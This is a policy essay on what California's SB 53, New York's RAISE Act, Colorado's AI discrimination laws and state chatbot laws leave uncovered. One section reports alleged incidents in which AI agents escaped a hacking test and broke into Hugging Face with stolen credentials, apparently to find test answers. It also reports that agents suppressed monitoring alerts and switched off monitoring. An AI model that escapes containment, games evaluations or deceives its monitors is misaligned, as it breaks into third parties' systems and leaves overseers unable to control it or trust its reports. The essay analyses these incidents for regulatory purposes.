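Suppose a screening model rejects a woman's application for a flat near her daughter's school because of a pattern linked to her race, and she finds another flat an hour away. Nobody has died or been injured, and she has lost no property, so even a million cases like hers on the same day would not count toward either threshold.

She has lost an opportunity and suffered an indignity. Many people would say the landlord wronged her even if the second flat had been better. EPIC's *New York AI Act Memo of Support* (2025) lists inaccuracy, bias, privacy risks, security vulnerabilities, opacity and unfairness among the problems the law should address. Some of these can cost money, but counting casualties and property damage is a poor way to detect any of them.

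Sociotechnical researchers, who study technology together with the people and institutions that use it, think the problem lies in how companies look for harm as well as how they count it. Chen and Metcalf made a similar argument in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2024), written for the research institute Data & Society. The Greenlining Institute suggested that, before releasing a system, developers involve the people it will affect. Developers of a model for care workers, for example, would ask the workers, older people and care recipients of color what could go wrong. A virologist testing for weapons risks would be unlikely to notice that the model's answers were condescending to the people it was meant to help.

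Lawmakers could still reasonably refuse to make companies assess everything that matters, because some harms are hard to measure. A regulator can detect lost opportunity by comparing selection rates across groups, but has only rough signs of indignity, such as complaints. Loss of trust is even harder to assess. A survey might show that people believe less of what they read than they did five years ago, but it couldn't show how much of the change came from one company's model, or whether people were wrong to become more sceptical.

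Existing law can also recognise some of these harms without a threshold. Courts in discrimination cases can award money for humiliation and distress after hearing from the person affected. That is probably a better way to judge an insult to someone's dignity than a developer's forecast, but it works only if the person finds out that a model rejected them.

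## The view that the definition also misses large-scale dangers

Even people who care only about catastrophes can think the definition is too narrow. Some researchers expect AI to do its worst damage gradually, without any single incident for a developer to foresee. A more practical complaint is that SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to tell the state about its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

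### Catastrophes that build up

The theoretical argument predates both laws and does not address either. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause human extinction or irreversible decline. Under the decisive hypothesis, this happens abruptly, typically because a superintelligent system pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom she quotes, thinks of a catastrophe as one decisive event "rather than any combination of events that is bad in sum". The single-incident condition in SB 53 and the RAISE Act makes much the same distinction, though for far smaller disasters.

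Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived. Kasirzadeh compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which has little effect by itself. In her example, set in 2040, convincing fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, mass surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts lead to market crashes, riots and eventually wars, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response.

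The attack on the grids in this story resembles a single incident, and a developer would have to assess its risk if the AI acted without meaningful human oversight. But in Kasirzadeh's account the attack is only the trigger, and a healthier society might have recovered from it. Neither law requires a developer to assess whether fakes made with its model, or the model's effect on jobs, are making recovery less likely.

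*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a large-scale danger that could arise without any attack. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Voters and consumers steer these systems deliberately, but workers also have influence because their labour is needed. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has a reason to listen to them, and would have much less reason if its revenue came from taxes on AI profits instead.

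Competition drives the process. A company that insists on close human oversight makes decisions more slowly than rivals that leave them to AI, so it loses business. Companies that profit from replacing people can then spend some of the profit to influence politics and culture, which makes it harder for voters to stop them. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

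Almost none of this fits the definition. The harm would have no identifiable date. Each model does what its owner wants, so none escapes human control, and replacing an accountant with AI is neither a cyberattack nor a crime. Kulveit and colleagues think the danger remains even if each system follows its designers' intentions, so a developer could test every model thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

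The financial threshold might not cover this scenario either. In the milder version, output grows quickly while people lose relative influence over the economy, but they don't necessarily lose any property. In the harsher version, AI outbids people for land and energy, and enormous numbers of people could die. Those deaths would probably count only under the weaker reading of the single-incident condition, which applies it only to property.

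### Whether one developer could assess them

An obvious objection is that these scenarios are speculative. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) finds both too technologically deterministic, because technology drives events and people mostly put up with the results. Both include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow things down, such as people organising against AI. He thinks it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition.

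Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated this. They write that people might notice what was happening and still fail to stop it, because economic pressure would also reshape the governments and cultures through which people might resist.

No society has gone through this kind of gradual change, so there is little evidence to settle the matter. Jedlička's view gets some support from California, which enacted audit bills and sued OpenAI within about four months of the July breach. But the breach was sudden and easy to describe in a headline. A slow fall in the share of decisions that people make would give legislators no single event to respond to, so the state's response to the breach is weak evidence of how they would handle it.

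Deciding which developer is responsible is a harder problem for a statute. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many agents, none of which causes a single defining event. It places much of the risk management downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are still met.

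Suppose 200,000 employers replace staff over ten years with models from six developers. Withdrawing any one developer's model would have changed very little, because employers would have bought one of the other five, so it would be hard to show that any one model contributed materially to the job losses. A developer that tried to assess the risk would mostly be forecasting the behaviour of its competitors, customers and the government.

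Kasirzadeh considers a similar objection, that the accumulative hypothesis is too complex to be useful. She replies that the complexity is an advantage because it points towards better monitoring of how harms compound. This is a fair defence of the research, but it gives developers no threshold to test against. She proposes that oversight bodies in different sectors share data, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole financial system, and that the most advanced AI also be subject to centralised oversight.

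Accumulative risk is therefore a better reason for governments to gather wider information than to add gradual disempowerment to each company's framework. Developers could still contribute. For example, a state could require them to publish figures on which kinds of work customers give to their models and how often a person checks the result.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test of the definition

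OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of their hacking ability and spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for the test's answers, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and reported no effect on its other customer-facing models and data.

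The agents' conduct fits the definition well. It was a cyberattack, and OpenAI, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, described it as evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Whether the agents also evaded OpenAI's control is open to dispute. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the phrase "loss of human control" in comments reported by Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. She said that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function, and that people had given the system its task and the access to do it. But the definition covers an unsupervised cyberattack even if the model evaded no one and people set its task.

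However, the harm was far too small to meet the definition. Nobody has reported an injury, and no public estimate appears to put the damage near $1 billion.

Because the definition concerns risk, OpenAI may still have had something to assess. A model that will break into a company to cheat on a test might also break into a bank or a hospital network. A large developer has to consider such an attack in advance if it could foreseeably pass either threshold. The breach is therefore poor evidence that the definition of catastrophic risk misses autonomous hacking, though it does show a gap in the separate list of critical safety incidents.

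### Why the breach may not have been reportable

New York uses the same list as California, so the result would be the same there after 1 January 2027, except that OpenAI would have less time to file any report it owed.

| Kind of critical safety incident | Does the July breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results | No, because no one reported an injury |
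| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Almost certainly not, because the harm was far below both thresholds |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results | No, even if OpenAI did lose control |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Possibly, depending on what the agents did to avoid detection |

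Three of the four kinds require harm to have already happened. If an escaped model destroyed business records worth $900 million without injuring anyone, none of those three would apply. If a thief copied the weights of a model that could help design a pathogen, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt, when the report might come too late to be useful.

The second kind does not seem to cover small-scale events. The risk in question is a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses, and it is hard to see how that has materialised when neither has happened. A regulator could argue that the risk materialises whenever the feared type of event occurs, even on a small scale, because the clause refers to "harm" without giving an amount. But the Office of Emergency Services does not seem to take this broader view, since its official testified in August that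 the breach did not meet the threshold.

#### When the deception clause might apply

The fourth kind requires no harm, so it is the most likely to cover a near miss. The agents got past OpenAI's controls, but that isn't necessarily deception, since they could have exploited a gap without misleading anyone. OpenAI said its agents used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face, which looks more like deception. But they used them against Hugging Face, and the clause covers only deception of the model's own developer. It would be more likely to apply if OpenAI's logs showed that the agents had disguised their activity from OpenAI's monitors.

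The exception for evaluations probably would not help OpenAI, even though all this began in one. It covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was testing whether the agents could exploit software flaws, not whether they would deceive OpenAI.

The remaining condition, materially greater catastrophic risk, is vaguer. Neither statute sets a baseline for the comparison, and the developer is the first to judge whether the condition is met. After a real break-in at another company, it would be hard to argue that the risk looked no greater than before.

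Some allegations in California's lawsuit come closer to what the clause covers. Attorney General Rob Bonta claims that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Ordinary internal use is not an evaluation, and suppressing an alert could well count as deception because it keeps the developer from learning something. But the clause covers a model that *uses* deceptive techniques, so OpenAI had nothing to report if its staff merely discovered that the agents could do this.

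An episode on 20 September falls more clearly outside the list. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. The report mentions no injury or deception, so OpenAI probably had no duty to tell the state. Yet the episode suggests that the company still could not reliably stop its agents two months after the breach.

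### What companies have told the state

No public source appears to show whether OpenAI or any other developer has reported a 2026 incident to the Office of Emergency Services. The official's testimony does not settle this, because a company could have filed a report as a precaution. The office must produce anonymised summaries from January 2027, which may give a first indication, though they will include only incidents the office has reviewed. New York's first summary is due a year later.

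The lawsuit suggests that the reporting system may be missing many incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had disclosed 27 of these publicly, according to IBTimes UK. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. Bonta also says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted documents. OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. It also says the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

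That last point has some merit. According to Engadget, Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had also left their test environments and got into three outside organisations. Those intrusions would not have been reportable either unless they had involved an injury, a very large loss or deception of Anthropic.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has called it a mistake that the law did not cover the OpenAI hack. In September he and Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the Assembly, joined an Illinois legislator in asking AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification. They explained that AI would probably advance faster than governments could act (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). They did not regard the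 pact as a substitute for legislation.

### Assessing a risk and reporting an event

SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks before harm occurs, but its duty to report incidents mostly applies afterward. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". OpenAI already had to consider such dangers before July. The breach gave it better evidence about them, and any new assessment of internal use should reach the state in one of the confidential summaries.

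Those summaries are a poor substitute for incident reports because a company can state its conclusions without disclosing the events behind them. For example, it could tell the state that new safeguards have made a dangerous escape unlikely without mentioning that there had been 80 escapes.

The number of escapes matters even if every one was harmless. Suppose one escape in 500 would lead to an attack that killed more than 50 people. After 80 escapes, a developer would have run about a 15 per cent chance of causing such an attack, and would most likely have had no deaths to report. The state could not estimate this risk without knowing how often models escape and how far they get. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for much the same reason.

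The main argument against making every loss of control reportable is that it would produce too many reports. Officials could waste a lot of time on events like some of the alleged incidents at OpenAI, in which agents went online during a test or misused shared software. A narrower trigger would avoid most of that. When OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, it proposed that developers monitor for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. Legislators could use the same test for reporting. It would cover the Hugging Face breach without requiring an injury or a dollar figure, and would probably leave out an agent that only opened a website it was supposed to avoid.

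California could add such a trigger to its list of critical safety incidents without changing the definition of catastrophic risk. Newsom's September order asked agencies how to make a range of loss-of-control incidents reportable, which suggests the state may take this approach. In New York, DIGIT can recommend changes to the RAISE Act in its annual report, but the first report isn't due until January 2028.

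## Whether Colorado's discrimination law filled the gap

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, is the usual example of a law that covers what SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave out. It would have made companies look for discrimination by AI systems in hiring, lending, housing and similar decisions. But Colorado postponed the law and then, in May 2026, before any of its duties applied, replaced it with a less demanding one.

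### What the 2024 law would have required

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability. Most of its duties concerned "high-risk" systems, which made consequential decisions or were a substantial factor in making them. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected a person's access to education, jobs, loans, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The law had no computing threshold or minimum revenue, so it covered even cheap résumé-scoring tools.

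Developers and deployers both had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable discrimination. Suppose a Denver company with 400 staff bought a tool to rank job applicants. The developer would have had to tell the company how it had tested the tool for discrimination and checked the training data for bias. The company would have had to run a risk-management programme and complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial change to the tool. The assessment would have had to analyse whether the tool created a foreseeable risk of discrimination and describe what the company had done to reduce that risk.

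If the company discovered that the tool had discriminated, it had 90 days to notify the state's Attorney General. A developer that learned of discrimination had the same deadline and also had to warn every other customer it knew of. Other employers using the tool would therefore have learned of a bias that one employer found, which is part of what the Greenlining Institute hoped to get from a state database of complaints.

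The public would have learned much less, because companies had to publish only a summary of how they managed the risk. The Attorney General could demand the assessments, but they were exempt from Colorado's open records law. Employers with fewer than 50 staff could skip the programme and the assessment if they met certain conditions, such as not training the tool on their own data.

### From delay to replacement

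Polis signed the law with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, as the National Law Review reported. Legislators could agree only on a delay, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). In a special session in August 2025, they moved the start to 30 June 2026.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December 2025. The order cites Colorado's law as an example of states making companies build ideological bias into their models, and claims that the law might force models to "produce false results" to avoid affecting protected groups differently. The order did not overturn any state laws, as Taft's *Executive Order 14365* explains, but it directed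 federal agencies to challenge some of them and to propose legislation that would preempt them. It also set up a litigation task force in the Justice Department and tied some broadband funding to states' willingness to pause enforcement of conflicting AI laws, according to Seyfarth's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Preempting State AI Laws* (2025).

#### The lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's Attorney General, Philip Weiser. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes four main arguments:

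- the law violates the First Amendment by forcing xAI to change what its model Grok tells users and to make disclosures on the state's terms;
- it regulates business outside Colorado, which the Constitution's Commerce Clause restricts;
- its central terms are too vague;
- it denies equal protection, because it exempts discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

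The complaint overstates that exemption. The statute exempts the use of a system for the sole purpose of *expanding a pool* of applicants, customers or participants. An employer could use AI to advertise a job to more women, but the wording doesn't clearly allow the employer to reject men for being men. The complaint is stronger on geography. The law could have covered a Colorado resident who applied for a job in Texas, but only if the employer also did business in Colorado.

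On 24 April, the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side, objecting that the law made companies prevent even unintentional disparities between groups. In its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), the department argued that a company facing liability would adjust its system by race or sex until the disparities disappeared. That could happen, because the law covered a system's impact as well as any intent behind it. But the law covered only *unlawful* impact, and a company can often reduce a disparity without considering anyone's race or sex. For example, if a tool marked applicants down for employment gaps, an employer could check whether gaps predict poor work and drop the criterion if they don't.

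No judge has decided who is right. Weiser agreed to a pause, and on 27 April a magistrate judge ordered him not to enforce the law or investigate violations until 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado finishes writing its rules to request that injunction, and the docket showed no request by mid-November.

Legislators were considering a replacement by 1 May and passed it on 12 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology* (2026). Polis signed it two days later.

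### What the replacement keeps

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers technology that materially influences consequential decisions in the same fields as before, except legal services.

| Duty | SB 24-205 (never in effect) | SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Take care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | None, though ordinary discrimination law still applies |
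| Impact assessment | Every year, and after substantial changes | None |
| Risk-management programme | Deployers | None |
| Tell the Attorney General about discrimination | Within 90 days | None |
| Give deployers information about the system | Including how the developer tested for discrimination | Intended uses, known risks and limits, and types of training data |
| Notify people before a decision | Directly, where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
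| Explain an adverse decision | The main reasons, the AI's contribution and the data used | The decision and the AI's role, within 30 days; more on request |
| Let people correct their data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Keep records | Assessments, for three years after the system's last use | Evidence of compliance, for three years after each decision |

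The new law no longer requires anyone to look for a pattern of discrimination. If the Denver company's tool rejected Black applicants at twice the rate of white ones, the company would have to tell each rejected applicant that it had used a tool, but would not have to compare the rates. An applicant who asked for a human review might get her rejection reversed without learning that the tool rejected Black applicants more often.

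Some parts of the new law are stronger. The person who reviews a decision must have training and the authority to change it, must look at the underlying evidence, and may not simply defer to the system. The law also requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer in discrimination suits under existing state law, and it voids contract clauses that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately. A developer that can't pass on the cost of its own bias has a financial reason to test for it. But the developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to, and only if someone notices the discrimination and sues.

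Enforcement will be limited. Only the Attorney General can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Legislators gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. The court's April order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session, so unless the court changes it, Weiser will not be able to act on violations that occur between 1 January and two weeks after the injunction ruling. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the case might also delay the law's start.

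### Federal objections after the repeal

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, released a proposed policy statement on AI accuracy. The commissioners had approved it 2–0, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The executive order had demanded the statement within 90 days (Moriarty, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, 2026), so it was almost four months late.

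The FTC's proposed policy statement is based on the idea that people generally use AI to get accurate results. A company that deliberately steers a model away from what users reasonably expect may therefore be deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with a state law (Steptoe, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, 2026). In its announcement, the FTC (2026) gave Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example of such a law and argued that federal law overrides it wherever the two conflict.

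That argument applies poorly to the replacement law, SB 26-189, which doesn't require anyone to change a model's outputs. Even so, PPC Land reported that the FTC was targeting the revised law. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, told the FTC that the agency cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced, and that it would itself violate the First Amendment by deciding which outputs are accurate enough. The FTC's statement would also be guidance, not a rule, so a court would not have to follow it.

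### How much of the gap the 2024 law could have filled

The 2024 law never took effect, so no company ever had to complete one of its impact assessments. Some may have prepared for it, but nobody yet knows how much discrimination the assessments would find or what they would cost. Colorado's experience therefore doesn't show that states can deal with discrimination separately.

The plan would also have protected few people outside the state. It defined a consumer as a Colorado resident, so it did not cover a Californian applying for a flat in Los Angeles or a New Yorker applying for a loan in Buffalo. About one American in 57 lives in Colorado, so if the biased hiring tool in the earlier example had rejected 40,000 people spread evenly across the country, about 700 would have been Coloradans. The others might have benefited indirectly, since an employer that found a bias in Denver would have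 had little reason to leave it in place in Sacramento. The replacement reaches slightly further, because it also seems to protect people from other states who apply for opportunities in Colorado.

The law also did not regulate general-purpose models as such. xAI claims that Grok was a high-risk system because customers can use it to screen résumés and process mortgage documents. If a court had agreed, the law would have covered at least one major general-purpose model because of its uses. But a developer had to guard only against discrimination arising from a system's "intended and contracted uses". A company would have had to consider hiring bias if it sold its model to employers for hiring, but if it sold the same model as a general assistant, it could have argued that hiring was not an intended or contracted use.

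The replacement law makes this exception explicit by excluding a chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids using its output in them. A frontier developer could list that restriction in its SB 53 transparency report and also rely on it to avoid a duty in Colorado.

At best, the 2024 law would have dealt with discrimination in eight fields in one state. Most interaction harms and many societal harms were outside its scope. It required companies to tell people when they were talking to an AI system, unless that was obvious, but it did not require them to assess whether a chatbot encouraged suicide, manipulated its users or spread false information.

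### Why Colorado gave up the wider duties

One explanation is that the duties were too broad to work. The best evidence is that the law's own backers had doubts long before the federal government intervened. In June 2024, four weeks after the signing, Polis, Weiser and Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had introduced the bill, announced that they wanted to revise the law. In May 2025 Polis, Weiser and several other Democrats asked legislators to postpone it until January 2027, and that August Weiser called it "really problematic". xAI collected these statements for its complaint, so the selection is not neutral, but all of them predate the executive order. Rodriguez also sponsored the replacement, which had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

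These doubts don't prove that companies could not have complied. When Polis signed the law, he worried that a patchwork of state rules would hamper innovation and competition. He could have raised that objection to the burden of state regulation even if the law had been clear. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) reports that businesses criticised the broad duties on risk management and impact assessments, but a company may call a duty unworkable when it could comply and the duty is only expensive.

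Even if Colorado's law was unworkable, a discrimination duty added to SB 53 might not be. It would apply to a handful of large frontier developers whose staff already write risk frameworks, whereas Colorado's duties would have applied to every employer, landlord and lender of moderate size that relied on such tools.

The other explanation is that industry and the federal government forced the change. Industry lobbying began early, and the software trade group BSA had marked up the statute by December 2024, as its *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) shows. Legislators also knew that the executive order had singled out their law, because the Colorado General Assembly's *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on its website, said so. By xAI's account, nobody had introduced a bill that session to amend the law when the company sued, but the law was gone five weeks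 later.

The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because legislators who wanted to change the law had to act that spring anyway. The session ended in the second week of May, and the law was due to take effect on 30 June. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) noted that efforts to amend the law were already under way.

The provisions legislators removed are better evidence of pressure. If the main problem was the law's breadth, they could have kept the assessments only for hiring or exempted more small businesses. They dropped the assessments, the duty of care and the term "algorithmic discrimination", which is close to what the law's ideological opponents wanted. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's AI policy, argues that federal rules should treat transparency as a legitimate protection, unlike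 "Colorado-style ideological mandates". But legislators who only wanted a cheaper law might have made the same cuts.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Doubts within Colorado came first, so they explain the decision to revise the law, and outside pressure may explain how much legislators cut.

Earlier drafts would help test this. If the versions legislators negotiated in 2025 had already dropped the duty of care and the assessments, the executive order and the lawsuit can't have caused those cuts. If a simpler assessment survived until April 2026 and then disappeared, pressure is the more likely cause, and letters and lobbying records might show whether it came from companies or from the federal government.

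Researchers could still test the separate question of whether the duties were workable. They could ask 30 employers of different sizes to complete the 2024 law's impact assessment for the same hiring tool, then record how long each took and whether they reached similar conclusions. If a company with 100 staff could finish in a week and most of the assessments agreed, the duty would be hard to call unworkable. If the assessments took months and employers disagreed about whether the tool was even high-risk, the law's critics would have a much stronger case than they have now.

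## Whether California's and New York's other laws fill the gap

California and New York already have rules in force on chatbots and hiring tools that fill part of the gap left by SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Some rules require businesses to check the automated tools they use for decisions such as hiring, and California will soon require companies to assess psychological harm to children before releasing a companion chatbot. Neither state seems to require anyone to assess whether a chatbot makes adults emotionally dependent or manipulates voters.

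### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave to other laws

Both acts have a savings clause, which keeps other laws in force. AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act describe the acts' duties in almost the same words, as "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law". The acts' duties don't relieve anyone of those other duties or limit existing rights and remedies. A developer can't defend itself against a rejected job applicant's discrimination suit by showing that it fully followed its frontier AI framework. The RAISE Act gives individuals no right to sue over breaches of the act, but someone harmed by a chatbot can still sue for negligence.

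SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco therefore couldn't order OpenAI to run extra bioweapons tests, but it could make local employers audit their hiring tools. The RAISE Act doesn't override local rules, so New York City's law on hiring tools remains in force.

A savings clause preserves only the law that already exists. Whether the omitted harms are covered depends on what the other laws require.

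### Seven sets of rules compared

| Rules | Who must comply | Harm covered | Assessment before release or use? | Results published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (January 2026) | Companies offering companion chatbots | Mainly suicide and self-harm, at any age | No | Suicide protocol; number of crisis referrals from July 2027 |
| California SB 1119, "Adam's Law" (mostly from July 2027) | Companies offering companion chatbots to children | Physical, financial and severe psychological harm to children, privacy intrusion, discrimination | Yes | Safety policy and audit summary, both high-level |
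| California Civil Rights Council rules (October 2025) | Employers with five or more staff, and their agents | Employment discrimination | No, but testing can count in court | No |
| California privacy agency rules (January 2026, in stages) | Larger businesses that use automated tools for significant decisions | Privacy harms, which may include discrimination | Yes, though existing uses have until the end of 2027 | No |
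| New York AI companion law (November 2025) | Companies offering AI companions | Suicide and self-harm; mistaking the AI for a person | No | No |
| New York chatbot law for minors (2027) | Companies offering most kinds of chatbot | Features considered unsafe for minors | No | No |
| New York City Local Law 144 (enforced since July 2023) | Employers and employment agencies | Race and sex bias in hiring and promotion | Yes, an independent audit | Yes, a summary with figures |

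Almost all of these duties fall on the company that runs a product or uses a tool on people. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) describes New York's 2026 session as a shift from regulating AI developers to regulating how people use AI. A frontier developer has to comply if it also runs a chatbot, as OpenAI does. But if 300 companion apps license the same model, each app's operator has its own duties and the model's developer has none for those apps. A flaw in the shared model could appear in 300 separate assessments, and no one would be required to connect them.

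### Companion chatbots in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The law could well cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT, because it exempts business and productivity chatbots only if they have no other use.

Operators must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must also publish details of the protocol. These duties protect adults as well as children. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referrals they made, and the office will post the data online.

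The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. If a company reports 90,000 referrals one year and 120,000 the next, its chatbot may have become more harmful, but the company may also have more users or better detection. SB 243 requires operators to measure suicidal ideation with evidence-based methods, but it limits the annual report to referral counts and descriptions of protocols.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often suicidal ideation occurred, including when the chatbot prompted it. Operators would also have had to undergo regular third-party audits and publish summaries of the findings. The enacted law dropped both requirements, but it lets an injured user sue for $1,000 per violation, or for actual damages if they are higher.

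#### Adam's Law

SB 1119 comes closest to giving an omitted harm the treatment that SB 53 gives catastrophic risk. Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and legislators named it after Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents sued OpenAI over his suicide. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires an operator that admits children to complete a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment must consider four kinds of harm that a child's use of the chatbot could cause:

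- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm;
- severe psychological or emotional harm that a reasonable child could foreseeably suffer;
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy;
- unlawful discrimination.

There is no minimum number of victims, and the harm doesn't have to come from a single incident. The operator must describe its methods and cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no other tests.

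The operator must then take measures that reasonably mitigate every risk it identified. This duty is heavier than SB 53's because SB 53 lets a developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards, and the penalties can also be larger. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 201 children could therefore cost more than the $1 million maximum under SB 53.

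The law ties risk assessments to releases, though some summaries, including Mondaq's, call them annual. A company could run an unchanged chatbot for three years without a new assessment. The law also requires independent audits, the first by January 2029 or before the chatbot's public release, whichever is later, and another every two years.

The public will see only part of this work. Operators must publish a child safety policy and a high-level summary of each audit, although the National Law Review reports that companies with less than $500 million in revenue are exempt from supplying audit summaries until 2032. The risk assessment provisions require operators to document their assessments but not to publish them. A parent could learn that a company tested for emotional harm but not how often the chatbot failed.

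SB 1119 shows that a duty to assess psychological harm can become law with at least one frontier developer's support, which bears on the argument that only a narrow bill can pass. OpenAI publicly supported the bill on the day Newsom signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Buffy Wicks, a coauthor of the bill, said in a California State Senate press release (2026) that legislators had negotiated with stakeholders for months. But protecting children is unusually popular with both parties, and a similar bill for adults might have met much more resistance.

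There is some sign of that resistance. In April 2026, while the bill was under consideration, a business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill's references to "users" seemed to create duties to adults. CalChamber's *Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) argued that a children's safety bill shouldn't do this without making it much clearer. The risk assessment in the enacted law concerns only child users. The letter may have contributed to this, though the timing alone can't prove it.

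An operator that bars children doesn't have to do the assessment. One that admits them can skip age checks if it gives every user the main protections meant for children, including limits on flattery and a default limit of two hours of use a day. Adults would benefit from some of these protections, but a company with many paying adult customers has little reason to impose them.

For six months in 2027, California's chatbot laws may also protect children less specifically than they do now. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties to known minors, such as reminding them every three hours to take a break. The deletion appears to take effect in January 2027, but most of the replacement duties start in July.

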